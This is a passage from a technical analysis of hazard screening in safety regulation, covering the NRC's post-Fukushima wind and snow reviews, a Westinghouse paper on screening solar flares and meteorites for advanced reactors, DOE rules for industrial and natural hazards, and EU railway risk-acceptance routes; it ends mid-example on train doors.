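In December 2011 Congress required the NRC to have reactor owners re-evaluate external hazards against current requirements. The agency gave priority to earthquakes and floods, and left out accidents of human origin because they had no direct link to Fukushima. Its staff reviewed the remaining natural hazards in 2015 and 2016, mostly with information they already had. NRC divided the work into four tasks:

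1. List the natural hazards that could threaten a plant, and keep those that need a general review, for example because new information or guidance has appeared.
2. Drop hazards, or excuse particular plants, because of conservative design, operating limits in the licence, low frequency or risk, or enough warning to prevent an accident.
3. Do a technical evaluation of whatever is left.
4. Decide whether to require anything more, such as changes to a particular plant.

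Four groups of hazards remained after the first task: high winds, snow and ice, extreme temperatures, and drought or other causes of low water. Geomagnetic storms were covered in separate reviews. The second task ended the review of extreme temperatures and low water. During a drought, for instance, operators have plenty of warning, and their licences require them to put the reactor in a safe condition if the cooling supply runs too low. If a downstream dam broke and the water drained suddenly, the staff expected operators to cool the fuel from other sources.

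In the first task, the staff based their decisions partly on whether the agency had written new guidance on a hazard since it licensed the plants. This was a weakness because a hazard that nobody had looked at again was less likely to get attention. Japan had no guidance on reassessing tsunamis, which was one reason its regulator asked so few questions.

Winds and snow needed more work because many plants were older than the 1975 Plan, and the guidance had changed again since. Plants licensed before the Plan had not allowed for the weight of an extreme 48-hour fall of snow or rain on top of a deep snowpack. For winds, NRC had issued new guidance in 2011 on debris thrown by hurricanes, a hazard that designers had treated as bounded by tornadoes. Debris can move faster in a hurricane because the zone of strongest wind is large and the debris stays in it throughout its flight, whereas debris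 from a tornado soon leaves the strongest wind. Under the current guidance, a two-ton car reaches 93 miles per hour in a 230-mile-per-hour tornado and 156 miles per hour in a slightly stronger hurricane.

The 1975 Plan assumed a speed of 68 miles per hour for a car thrown by a tornado. About two-thirds of the plants were designed for a lower car speed than the latest guidance specifies. Most, however, were designed for a wind speed of 360 miles per hour, well above the current figure for tornadoes.

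The staff then calculated how fast a car would have to be travelling to break a concrete wall, which a compliance check does not include. Using the building code's limit on how far the wall may deform, a 12-inch wall withstood 110 miles per hour and an 18-inch wall 180. With a less cautious limit, the 12-inch wall withstood 200. The rarest hurricanes at four coastal plants could throw a car faster than 110 miles per hour, so the staff read those plants' storm procedures. Operators there shut the reactor down before hurricane-force winds arrive and look for loose objects that could become debris. This is a reasonable way to look for a cliff edge, and the walls did not seem to have one near the design speed.

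The evidence on smaller, penetrating debris was weaker. Eight sites had designs that either fell short of the current guidance or had never included a tornado, so the staff went back to the submittals of the 1990s. Five sites had calculated their risk from wind, with results of up to about 3×10⁻⁵ per year. The other three had inferred from compliance with the 1975 Plan that it was below 10⁻⁶. A claim to have met an old standard is poor evidence that a plant can cope with debris outside its design.

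NRC concluded that neither winds nor snow required further regulatory action. For winds, its staff relied on conservative design, the warning time before hurricanes, the low calculated risks, and equipment that plants had acquired since Fukushima to keep fuel cool after a loss of power. They judged the risks by a test for new requirements, under which they recommend no action if a change would cut core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁵ per year. This threshold is ten times the one used to screen out hazards in the 1990s, and it is used to decide whether an improvement is worth requiring, not whether the risk is negligible. Indian Point 2, at 3×10⁻⁵ per year, exceeded the threshold, but the new equipment addressed the main accident there.

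Inspectors had found plants that did not match their own design basis for tornado debris. In 2015 the agency gave such plants up to five years' leniency, because damaging debris would strike at most 4×10⁻⁴ times per year even in the worst region, and the agency counted only a core damage frequency of 10⁻³ as high risk. If any of these plants had closed the hazard in the 1990s by claiming that their design met the Plan, that claim may have been false.

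Early results from newer risk analyses also suggested that more common storms posed a greater danger than extreme tornadoes and hurricanes. The more common storms cut off outside power and damaged useful equipment that was not classified as safety equipment. At one site, station blackouts accounted for 87% of the core damage frequency from wind. Comparing old and new design wind speeds does not address this risk, because much of it comes from winds that the protected buildings can easily withstand.

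### Thresholds without reasons

The accident also led the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to set up a group on external hazards. The group surveyed screening practice in six countries and several international organisations. It reports in the agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) that almost none of the documents it reviewed dealt with uncertainty, and that many gave numerical thresholds but no reasons for choosing them.

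The thresholds differ widely. Swiss guidance lets an analyst drop a hazard if a bounding analysis puts its contribution to core or fuel damage below 10⁻⁹ per year, a thousandth of the American limit. A European research project recommended 10⁻⁷. Some of this variation may be justified, since countries have different plants and safety goals, but a reader cannot judge that without knowing the reasons for each threshold.

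Documents often also fail to say whether the limit applies to the mean, the median or some upper estimate. The median is the value that the true frequency is equally likely to exceed or fall below, while the mean is the probability-weighted average, which a few very high possibilities can pull up. The survey mentions an estimate for a small leak of reactor coolant whose plausible range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ per year. If the uncertainty about a hazard is as wide, and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation on that scale is

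$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 1000}{2\times1.645} \approx 2.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 9.$$

A hazard with a median of 3×10⁻⁷ per year then has a mean of about 2.7×10⁻⁶. It passes a limit of 10⁻⁶ if the analyst uses the median and fails if the analyst uses the mean. The American risk-analysis standard specifies means, while Finland uses medians to set its design basis.

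The Nuclear Energy Agency adds that critics can be unfair in singling out external hazards for their uncertainty, since the uncertainty about an ordinary coolant leak may be just as large. It also suggests a possible reason for a threshold. Risk analyses of nuclear plants leave out pandemics, wars and very large asteroids, so perhaps analysts may also drop hazards that are rarer than these. This argument is not very convincing, because a flood isn't acceptable just because a war is more likely, particularly if the owner could prevent the flood damage by fitting a better door.

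A more promising suggestion is to build physical limits into the statistics. For example, the amount of water vapour in the air limits how hard it can rain, and the height of a dyke can limit the level of a river. But the limit has to be right. Before 2011, many Japanese scientists would have put the limit for earthquakes at the Japan Trench below magnitude 9.

### When to repeat a screening

Under current guidance, a screening can become outdated. EPRI calls the results of a screening a snapshot of the plant's design and the hazard data at one time, and recommends checking each year for new information on hazards. Analysts may have to repeat the screening if new data or climate projections change a hazard's frequency or intensity, if land use or industry near the plant changes, if a risk-analysis standard is revised, or if the regulator makes a new demand. EPRI advises using a lower threshold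 near a cliff edge but doesn't specify how much lower, and the analyst still has to know where the edge is.

Britain relies on periodic safety reviews, which may be ten years apart, and a hazard estimate can change greatly in that time. TEPCO's tsunami estimate rose from 5.7 metres to a possible 15.7 in about six years. A yearly check would have been quicker, but TEPCO already had the higher figure from its own engineers. It had no rule for what to do while experts disagreed about that figure, and a trigger that only starts another study would not have provided one.

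The IAEA recommends that when a new estimate exceeds the old one, the operator and regulator take interim measures before the dispute is settled. The owner of the Tokai Daini plant, another Japanese company, had done something close to this. The civil engineers' method gave a tsunami height of 4.88 metres at the plant, which required no new protection. In 2007 the local government's disaster plan implied 5.72 metres, and the company raised the wall around its seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there.

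## New reactor designs: screening at one in a hundred million per year

For the newest American reactors, the threshold for core damage has dropped from 10⁻⁶ per year to about 10⁻⁸, so analysts screening hazards have to estimate even lower frequencies than TEPCO did for large tsunamis. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) shows with worked examples that even solar flares and meteorites are hard to dismiss at that level.

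The five authors work for Westinghouse, which sells the AP1000, one of the reactors concerned. They want the industry to relax the threshold or leave some hazards out, which would save their employer work. But they publish their inputs, so readers can check the arithmetic.

### Why the threshold falls

NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, a guide to the risk analyses that the agency accepts, repeats the three screening criteria but qualifies them for new designs with much lower risk, such as a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁶ per year from internal events (failures that start inside the plant). Under the guide, analysts should adjust the quantitative threshold to that lower baseline, because screening is meant to show that a hazard's contribution is not significant.

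The AP1000's core damage frequency from internal events is about 4×10⁻⁷ per year. Under the old threshold, an analyst could drop a hazard contributing 9×10⁻⁷ per year, more than twice as much as all internal events combined. The risk model would then omit most of the plant's risk. This is a good reason to scale the threshold if the aim is a complete picture of the risk, but a hazard above the new threshold isn't necessarily dangerous in absolute terms.

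NRC gives no formula for the adjustment. Fiely and colleagues infer one from another NRC guide, which treats a total core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ as the limit for plants using risk analysis to support voluntary changes. The old threshold of 10⁻⁶ is 1% of that limit, though it was already in the 1991 guidance, so this may be a later justification. For a design with a baseline of about 10⁻⁶, 1% is 10⁻⁸. The alternative test becomes a hazard frequency below 10⁻⁷ with a conditional core damage probability below 0.1. For the AP1000, 1% of the baseline would be 4×10⁻⁹, so a threshold of 10⁻⁸ is more lenient than the 1% rule.

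How much harder the new test is depends on the hazard. Let $B$ be the baseline core damage frequency, $f$ the hazard frequency and $p$ the conditional core damage probability. The hazard passes if

$$f\,p < 0.01\,B.$$

A solar flare affects a plant mainly by cutting off outside power. If the new design improves protection against that loss by the same factor as protection against internal failures, $p$ falls in proportion to $B$ and the test is no harder than before. But a large meteorite destroys any plant it hits, so $p = 1$ whatever the design, and the test gets stricter as the plant gets safer.

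### Solar flares

Solar flares can set off magnetic storms on Earth, which drive currents through long power lines. These currents can destabilise the grid or ruin transformers, so a nuclear plant may lose outside power for a long time. Flares may also damage digital control systems, which are more common in new plants.

Fiely and colleagues ignore small flares, which have negligible effects. They assume that any storm stronger than that of March 1989 cuts off outside power, and that a flare larger than any observed also disables the control systems. In both cases they take the conditional core damage probability to be about 10⁻⁶:

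$$\text{moderate: } 1.961\times10^{-2} \times 10^{-6} \approx 2.0\times10^{-8} \text{ per year}$$

$$\text{large: } 1.25\times10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} \approx 1.3\times10^{-9} \text{ per year}$$

They describe the moderate class as being at the threshold, but it is about twice the threshold on its own. The total is 2.1×10⁻⁸.

This result is fragile because the conditional probability is given only as "on the order of 1.0E-06 or smaller". If it were 4×10⁻⁷, the total would be about 8×10⁻⁹ and flares would pass the test. No nuclear plant lost outside power in the 1989 storm, so assuming that every stronger storm would cut it is pessimistic. But using the same conditional probability for large flares looks optimistic, since the operators would have lost their control systems too. If that made core damage ten times as likely, large flares alone would contribute 1.25×10⁻⁸ and fail the test.

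The moderate frequency comes from Love (2012), in *Credible occurrence probabilities for extreme geophysical events*. It is three storms divided by the 153 years from 1859 to 2012. For $k$ events in $\tau$ years, Love gives an approximate 95% interval of

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\left[(\sqrt{k}-1)^2,\ (\sqrt{k}+1)^2\right].$$

With three storms, the estimated rate runs from 0.0035 to 0.049 per year, a range that also appears in Love's slides, *Uncertainties in estimates of the occurrence rate of rare space weather events*. Multiplied by 10⁻⁶, the lower end is about a third of the threshold and the upper end is almost five times it. Love's later paper, *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (2021), puts the chance of a storm stronger than that of 1989 at 0.246 per solar cycle of about 11 years, or between 0.02 and 0.03 per year. Nine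 more years of research have therefore not clearly shown whether the hazard falls above or below the threshold.

### Estimating the frequency of something nobody has seen

The frequency of large flares comes from a record with no events in it. Dividing zero events by 400 years gives a frequency of zero, which is no use to someone who wants to know how common such flares might be. Fiely and colleagues instead add half an event:

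$$\frac{0 + 0.5}{400} = 1.25\times10^{-3} \text{ per year}.$$

The half comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a spread of possible frequencies and updates it with the data. If events occur independently at a constant frequency $\lambda$, the probability of seeing $n$ of them in $T$ years is proportional to $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda T}$. A common starting point when little is known, the Jeffreys prior, gives each frequency a weight proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. Its attraction is that the answer is the same whether the analyst works with events per year or with years between events. Multiplying the two gives

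$$\lambda^{\,n-1/2}\,e^{-\lambda T},$$

a gamma distribution with a mean of $(n+0.5)/T$.

With no events in 400 years, the 90% range of this distribution runs from about 5×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻³ per year, a factor of a thousand. The mean depends only on the length of the record, so the rule would give 1.25×10⁻³ per year for any event that has not happened in 400 years, including impossible ones. Getting the mean down to 10⁻⁸ per year from an absence of events alone would require a record of 50 million years.

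The 400-year record is indirect, because nobody was measuring flares in the 1600s. Astronomers were drawing sunspots, and a flare much larger than those measured in recent decades would need spots big enough to see with the naked eye. The records show no spots that large. Fiely and colleagues accept that a lower estimate would probably have to come from a physical model of the sun rather than from more statistics.

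It is also unclear whether only an unprecedented flare could damage control systems. The Carrington storm of 1859 was about three times as strong as the 1989 storm, and no digital control system has been exposed to a storm of comparable strength. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, estimate the chance of another within ten years at 10.3% if storm strengths follow a power law and 3.0% if they follow a lognormal distribution. These are roughly 0.011 and 0.003 per year, both higher than the frequency that Fiely and colleagues use for flares that damage control systems. According to *The extreme magnetic storm of 1–2 September 1859*, data on the most intense events are too sparse to estimate their probabilities with reasonable accuracy.

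### Meteorites

Meteorites offer more data, because astronomers can count asteroids before they hit. Collins, Melosh and Marcus (2005), in *Earth Impact Effects Program*, give the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than $L$ kilometres as about $1148\,L^{-2.354}$, and each has a chance of about 1.6×10⁻⁹ per year of hitting the Earth. Multiplying these gives the formula that Fiely and colleagues use:

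$$f(>L) = 1.8368\times10^{-6}\,L^{-2.354} \text{ per year}.$$

They then use the program to find how far from the impact the blast wind exceeds 100 miles per hour, and they count every impact within that radius $r$ of the plant. The frequency at the site is the worldwide frequency times the damaged share of the Earth's surface. For objects of 25 to 50 metres, this gives

$$8.73\times10^{-3} \times \frac{\pi \times 24^2}{5.10\times10^{8}} \approx 3.1\times10^{-8} \text{ per year}.$$

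Their seventeen size ranges condense to seven:

| Diameter (m) | Impacts per year on Earth | Damage radius (km) | Impacts per year affecting the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,500 | 7.07×10⁻⁷ | 1,350 | 7.9×10⁻⁹ |
| 100 to 1,500 | 4.1×10⁻⁴ | 50 to 400 | 1.16×10⁻⁸ |
| 75 to 100 | 4.0×10⁻⁴ | 26 | 1.7×10⁻⁹ |
| 50 to 75 | 1.3×10⁻³ | 22 | 3.9×10⁻⁹ |
| 25 to 50 | 8.7×10⁻³ | 24 | 3.1×10⁻⁸ |
| 10 to 25 | 0.083 | 1 | 5×10⁻¹⁰ |
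| 3 to 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 9.3×10⁻⁹ |

The paper's total is 6.15×10⁻⁸ per year, but its printed rows add up to 6.59×10⁻⁸. Fiely and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it doesn't affect their conclusion because both figures are more than six times the threshold.

The radius for objects of 25 to 50 metres is correct for the object they seem to have modelled, even though it is wider than the radius for the next larger size. Their radii match the largest object in each range. With their inputs, the equations of Collins and colleagues give an explosion about 7.7 km up for a 50-metre rock and about 1.4 km up for a 75-metre rock. The blast from the higher explosion merges with its reflection from the ground, which strengthens it further out, so the smaller rock does damage over a slightly wider area.

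However, a 50-metre rock does not represent the whole range well. By the same equations, rocks smaller than about 40 metres explode so high that the wind on the ground never reaches 100 miles per hour, and over 80% of the objects in the range are that small. If we give these smaller rocks the 1 km radius that the paper uses for direct hits, the row falls from 3.1×10⁻⁸ to about 5×10⁻⁹ and the total to about 4×10⁻⁸.

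The figure in the row for the smallest objects is also too high. Fiely and colleagues assume that each of these objects devastates everything within 1 km, although by the program's equations a 10-metre rock would explode about 31 km up. Some iron objects get through the atmosphere, but only about 2 to 10% of the asteroids that hit it are iron. The wind criterion is severe too. By the same equations, a 100-mile-per-hour blast wind corresponds to a pressure rise of about a fifth of an atmosphere, slightly less than the level that badly damages the roof of a wooden house. Fiely and colleagues acknowledge that a reactor building should withstand more than that.

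Some of the other assumptions are optimistic. Fiely and colleagues note that an object wider than 1.5 km would cause a global catastrophe, so scaling its frequency down by area may be wrong. If every such impact led to core damage, that row would be 7.07×10⁻⁷, about twelve times the rest of the table combined, though the total would still pass the old threshold. They also consider only impacts on land. Impacts at sea are more than twice as likely, and the estimate leaves out the tsunamis they would cause. Fiely and colleagues treat the air blast as the bounding effect, but seismic shaking reached furthest in the examples Collins and colleagues studied.

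The total is therefore not an upper bound on the true risk, because its understated terms could outweigh its overstated ones. The largest row is about six times too high by the paper's own criterion, but another could be ninety times too low. Failing the test also does not show that the risk is significant, only that a more careful calculation is needed.

The paper's volcano example rests on weaker evidence. It estimates the frequency of a Yellowstone super-eruption as 1.4×10⁻⁶ per year, and uses a British newspaper article for the distances at which an eruption would devastate or seriously affect a site. A plant close enough to be certain of destruction would fail even the old threshold. For a plant further away, the conditional core damage probability would have to be below about 0.7% to meet the new threshold, compared with about 70% for the old one.

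### Westinghouse's proposals

Fiely and colleagues suggest three changes, unranked. One is to compare each hazard with the plant's total risk, not only with the risk from internal events. For the AP1000, they add 4×10⁻⁷ for internal events, 2×10⁻⁷ for floods, 7×10⁻⁷ for fires and a "seismic penalty" of 9×10⁻⁷, which gives a total of 2.2×10⁻⁶. One percent of that is roughly 2×10⁻⁸ (an earlier version of the paper gave 2×10⁻¹⁰). Another change is to keep the threshold fixed when analysts update the risk model.

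Setting the limit relative to total risk is reasonable in principle, since the significance of a hazard depends on all the other risks. But flares, at 2.1×10⁻⁸, are screened out if the limit is 2.2×10⁻⁸ and kept if it is 2×10⁻⁸. Meteorites exceed both limits. Awkwardly, a more pessimistic figure for earthquakes also raises the limit, which makes every other hazard easier to screen out.

They also propose that analysts stop refining frequency estimates for events that would damage the core whatever the design, because engineers would learn nothing useful from the result. They support this with the NRC's health objectives, which limit a neighbour's risk of prompt death from reactor accidents to a thousandth of the risk from other accidents. *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events* (Grabaskas, Chen and Denning, 2022) puts that limit at 5×10⁻⁷ per year. Even if every case of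 core damage killed everyone nearby, the meteorite total would be only about 13% of the limit. The absolute risk is therefore a good argument for spending less effort on these estimates.

The argument about the design is weaker, because the analyst has often just assumed that core damage is certain. In the meteorite table, that certainty follows from the 100-mile-per-hour criterion. An analyst who assumes core damage to save work should not then be able to drop the hazard because core damage is unavoidable. Even if no design would survive, the company can still choose where to build.

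The narrowest proposal is to exclude events that would devastate a continent or the whole world, because the harm from the reactor would be tiny by comparison. Fiely and colleagues say past peer reviews suggest that current guidance may already allow this. The proposal is hard to object to for meteorites over 1.5 km wide, though excluding them still leaves a frequency of about 5.8×10⁻⁸ per year from smaller ones. Fiely and colleagues would also exclude super-eruptions for plants within 60 miles of them. This is less convincing, because radioactive material could reach people further away who had survived the eruption.

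### Testing the margin instead

Grabaskas and colleagues met a similar problem in a different licensing scheme for advanced reactors. Under that scheme, analysts study event sequences in detail down to a fixed frequency of 5×10⁻⁷ per plant per year, using the 95th percentile of the estimated frequency. In a trial analysis of earthquakes, uncertainty about how often the strongest ones occur largely determined the results.

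Their remedy is to test the plant against a stated multiple of its design earthquake. If engineers have 95% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 5% at 1.67 times the design level, the sequence needs no further regulatory action. This avoids the least certain part of the frequency estimate. NRC staff first recommended a factor of 2 and EPRI recommended 1.5, and the commissioners settled on 1.67. Grabaskas and colleagues warn that a multiple may make no sense for hazards with a physical limit.

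This check is much closer to meeting a standard than to estimating a risk. It improves on a claim of compliance alone because it tests for a cliff edge just above the design basis, but the design level still has to be right. A factor of 1.67 would not have protected Fukushima Daiichi, where the floodwater reached about five times the licensed design height.

NRC's guide changes the quantitative threshold for new reactors but not the compliance criterion, so a designer can apparently still screen out a hazard by meeting the 1975 Standard Review Plan. But tornadoes beyond the Plan's criteria have a frequency of about 10⁻⁷ per year, ten times the new threshold. A robust plant would probably survive most of these tornadoes, so the risk may still be low enough, but the designer would have to show that the conditional core damage probability is below 0.1, which compliance with the Plan does not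 establish.

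## US nuclear sites and European railways: when a recognised code is enough

Unlike the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the rules in two other regimes were written specifically for deciding when compliance is enough. At the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites, contractors can leave ordinary workplace hazards out of the nuclear safety analysis because established codes cover them. On European railways, a company changing part of the system can treat a hazard as acceptable once a recognised code controls it. Both regimes also have rules for hazards that a code covers only partly or was never meant to cover.

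### Ordinary hazards at nuclear sites

The U.S. Department of Energy's sites include laboratories, weapons plants and waste stores, and contractors run most of them. For each nuclear facility above a certain hazard level, the contractor writes a "documented safety analysis", which is in effect a safety case. The department's nuclear safety rules require this document to address all hazards, radiological or not. Read literally, this requirement would cover every ladder and hot pipe on the site.

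To keep the work manageable, analysts may leave out a "standard industrial hazard". The Nuclear Energy Agency gives the definition from a 2003 handbook, which has three conditions:

1. People understand the hazard well.
2. Adequate safety guidance exists for the way the site uses it.
3. Compliance with workplace safety regulations or consensus standards can control it adequately.

The definition depends heavily on the word "adequate" but includes no test for it. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2014 standard for preparing safety analyses uses a description that is easier to check, namely that workers routinely encounter these hazards in general industry and construction. Its examples include electrocution, falling objects, confined spaces, lasers and burns from hot surfaces.

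The exclusion is meant to save effort. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Requirements Table* (2015) reproduces an older warning to contractors against spending analysis resources on hazards that national codes already regulate "without the need for special analysis".

This differs from the screening of winds and floods at reactors. An electric shock can easily kill a worker, and nobody has shown that the risk is below a threshold. Analysts leave the hazard out of the nuclear analysis because a separate worker safety programme, with its own federal rule, has to deal with it. The department considers the programme adequate to control such hazards. But the argument depends on how well the contractor runs the programme, and a contractor that ran it badly could still write the same sentence in its safety analysis.

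The department lets analysts exclude many chemicals on similar grounds, but with more exact limits. They may exclude substances with no known or suspected toxic properties, and containers small enough for one person to handle safely, which as a guideline means less than about 5 gallons of a liquid, 40 pounds of a solid or 10 pounds of a compressed gas. They may also exclude household products such as bleach, but only in the form, quantity and concentration sold to the public, so they could not exclude a tanker of bleach. None of these exclusions applies to extraordinarily toxic substances such as nerve agents.

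### When an ordinary hazard comes back

Whether a hazard is "standard" depends on what it could do in a particular building. The U.S. Department of Energy keeps an ordinary hazard in the nuclear analysis, or brings it back, for any of these reasons:

- It could start an accident or contribute to a significant release of radioactive or other hazardous material. Even 115-volt wiring counts if it could start such a fire.
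- The site has more of it than general industry normally does, or uses it in an unusual way. For example, radiation can split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen can collect in a tank and explode.
- It could stop operators from managing the facility safely. A large leak of very cold liquid or compressed gas can displace the air in a room and suffocate the people who are supposed to respond.

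One of the department's examples is a 440-volt cable in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet where workers handle dangerous material through gloves fixed into the wall. The cable can give someone a shock, and the electrical code is enough to address that hazard. The cable can also start a fire, which may release radioactive material, so the fire stays in the nuclear analysis even if the cable fully complies with the code. The code was presumably written for ordinary buildings, where a small electrical fire would not release radioactive material.

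The analysts then have to describe the fire and estimate its consequences without the facility's normal protection, assuming that sprinklers and ventilation filters do not work and that no operator intervenes. A radiation dose of 25 rem or more to a member of the public counts as a high consequence, as does 100 rem or more to a worker 100 metres away. The analysts identify controls that could prevent the fire or limit its effects, and for the serious cases they repeat the estimate with those controls in place.

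These rules address a documented problem in which contractors may apply a workplace code to quantities or uses outside its scope. Contractors seem to have needed clearer instructions about this. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Frequently Asked Questions*, the department revised the standard because it had more than 20 years of experience with the previous version and had promised an independent oversight board a revision. Clearer screening of industrial and chemical hazards was among the main changes. The rules still rely on an analyst noticing that a familiar object has an unusual role, and a certificate of compliance does not show this.

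The department also restricts quantified screening. Contractors may not dismiss a physically possible accident in the facility's operations just because its estimated frequency is below 10⁻⁶ per year. The department's example is a "red oil" explosion, which can happen when certain solvents and nitric acid overheat together. Contractors can exclude an accident if it would take a long series of unlikely human errors that nobody had any reason to make. Otherwise they must show convincingly that physical laws rule it out, without relying on the facility's safety features.

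This restriction is sensible because a low estimated frequency often depends on valves, alarms and procedures working properly. If analysts dropped the accident because of that estimate, the safety case might no longer give a reason to maintain those safeguards.

### Natural hazards on the same sites

Natural hazards need a different approach, because the same storm could cause much more harm at a plutonium store than at an office. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Analysis and Design Criteria for DOE Facilities* (2016), engineers assign each important structure or piece of equipment at a nuclear facility to one of five design categories, separately for earthquakes, winds, floods, precipitation and volcanic eruptions. The category depends on how badly a failure would harm workers and the public if nothing limited the effects. An office with no chemical or toxic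 hazards follows the International Building Code.

The category then determines the return period, which is the average time between events at least as severe as the one the structure is designed for. The return period determines the load on the structure and therefore how strong it has to be, as Hanif (2017) explains in slides on the standard. Items whose failure would do little harm have the same performance goals as commercial buildings, and all other items have stricter goals.

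The Nuclear Energy Agency summarises the return periods in the 2016 standard. Dividing one by the return period gives the frequency of anything worse:

| Hazard | Return period of the design event (years) | Frequency of a worse event (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 50,000 to 125,000 | 8×10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻⁵ |
| Hurricane or other straight-line wind | 2,500 to 6,250 | 1.6×10⁻⁴ to 4×10⁻⁴ |
| Flood | 100 to 25,000 | 4×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |

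A reviewer can therefore read the frequency $H(d)$ directly from the design category. The frequency also shows how much the design relies on reserve strength. For earthquakes, the goals for the three highest categories allow a structure to exceed its acceptable damage at most 10⁻⁴, 4×10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵ times per year. Suppose a building designed for a 2,500-year wind had to meet the loosest of these goals. Winds beyond the design come 4×10⁻⁴ times per year, so the share of them that causes failure could be at most

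$$\frac{10^{-4}}{4\times10^{-4}} = 0.25.$$

The building would have to survive the other three-quarters on strength that the design wind alone does not guarantee.

The design event also determines where the accident analysis stops. When contractors choose accidents for detailed study, they may leave out natural events more severe than the department requires the facility to withstand. They may leave out man-made external events, such as aircraft crashes, only if a conservative calculation puts the frequency below 10⁻⁶ per year. A contractor can leave out winds beyond a 6,250-year design even though they are 160 times as frequent as a crash at the 10⁻⁶ limit. The difference in actual risk is probably much smaller, because the building may survive those winds, particularly if its engineers also designed it for a tornado. Federal rules also require the contractor to consider whether accidents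 beyond the design basis need analysis.

Sites have to review their natural hazard assessments at least every ten years, and the standards change too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Analysis and Design Criteria for DOE Facilities* (2025) replaces the 2016 edition for contractors of the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, who should explain any deviation if they use an older edition. A correction three months later clarified that engineers assessing a privately funded facility should calculate the public's dose at the company's own fence, not at the distant boundary of the surrounding Idaho laboratory, or else calculate the dose to a worker 100 metres away. The dose will usually be higher at a nearby fence than at a distant one, so the assumed location of the public can affect a building's design category.

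### Three routes on European railways

The railway rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015. They apply to changes such as new trains, new signalling or a reorganisation that affects operations or maintenance. If a change affects safety, the company making it, known as the proposer, first decides whether it is significant. The proposer considers the worst credible failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether anyone could monitor or reverse it. It must also count earlier changes that were too small to be significant individually, so that it cannot avoid the process by splitting up a large change.

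If the change is significant, the proposer lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a hazard record. It can use expert judgement to set aside hazards whose risk is so small that further protection would be unreasonable, as long as these risks together stay below a defined share of the total risk. The American reactor criteria of 1991 tested each hazard separately and set no limit on their combined risk. The proposer must show that the risk from each remaining hazard is acceptable by one or more of three routes: codes of practice, comparison with a reference system, or explicit risk estimation.

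The proposer chooses the route. An independent assessor checks the process and its results, but is not allowed to impose a different route. The European Commission says in the regulation's introduction that companies often use explicit estimation for complex or innovative changes.

**Codes of practice.** A code has to satisfy three conditions:

1. The railway industry widely recognises it. If not, the proposer has to justify the code, and the assessor has to accept it.
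2. It is relevant to controlling this hazard in this system. Successful use of the code in similar cases is enough to establish this.
3. Assessors can see it on request.

European technical specifications and official national rules can also serve as codes under certain conditions. When a qualifying code controls a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. The proposer enters the code in the hazard record as a safety requirement and must demonstrate compliance before the change goes ahead. The railway company maintains the record once the system is in operation.

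If the proposer departs from any part of a code, it has to show that its alternative is at least as safe. If the code cannot make the risk acceptable, the proposer has to find additional safety measures through one of the other two routes.

The conditions for codes are reasonable, but none requires an estimate of the risk that remains after compliance. Wide recognition shows that experts agree on a code, which is weaker than showing that it works. The Japanese civil engineers' tsunami method would probably have met equivalent conditions before 2011, because the whole industry used it and plants had operated for decades without a disaster. Experience is better evidence on railways, where most dangerous failures happen often enough for engineers to learn from them. It is weaker evidence for rare accidents and new technology.

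The proposer can compare its system with a reference system, which is an existing system that has proved acceptably safe in use. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces, and must work under similar operational and environmental conditions. It must also still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place, so a company cannot copy a design that regulators tolerate only because it is old. Where the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe or find additional safety measures.

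**Explicit risk estimation.** The proposer can estimate the risk in words, in numbers or both. For electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones, the European Commission sets numerical targets for failures that could lead directly to an accident, meaning without any other failure:

| Typical accident | Highest frequency of failure per operating hour |
|---|---|
| Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ |
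| Very few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ |

These targets do not apply to purely mechanical systems or to the railway as a whole. In the 2015 amendment, the European Commission renamed such figures from "risk acceptance criteria" to "harmonised design targets". Countries can require stricter targets through national rules, and a proposer can use a looser one if it shows that this maintains the country's existing level of safety.

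As well as meeting the target, the proposer must control systematic faults, such as a design mistake present in every copy of a product, by following processes from recognised standards. The quantified route therefore relies partly on compliance, because a calculation based on random breakdowns gives little information about design mistakes.

The Commission also requires that minor changes in the assumptions not significantly change the resulting requirements. The American flood estimates with a cliff edge would have failed this test.

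### A train door by each route

Suppose a company buys 100 new trains, and one hazard is that a door opens while a train is moving. The figures and design details in this example are invented.

The company might use a recognised code that requires the control system to keep every door locked above walking speed. The company checks that the code covers this kind of door, records the code as a safety requirement, and tests the doors against it. If the emergency release differs from the one in the code, the company must show that its version is at least as safe, but it still doesn't have to estimate how often a door will open.

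Alternatively, the company could point to 500 older trains with the same door system on similar lines. If each has run 5,000 hours a year for 20 years, the fleet has accumulated 5×10⁷ hours. Suppose no door has ever opened on the move. If such failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

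$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{5\times10^{7}} = 6\times10^{-8} \text{ per hour}.$$

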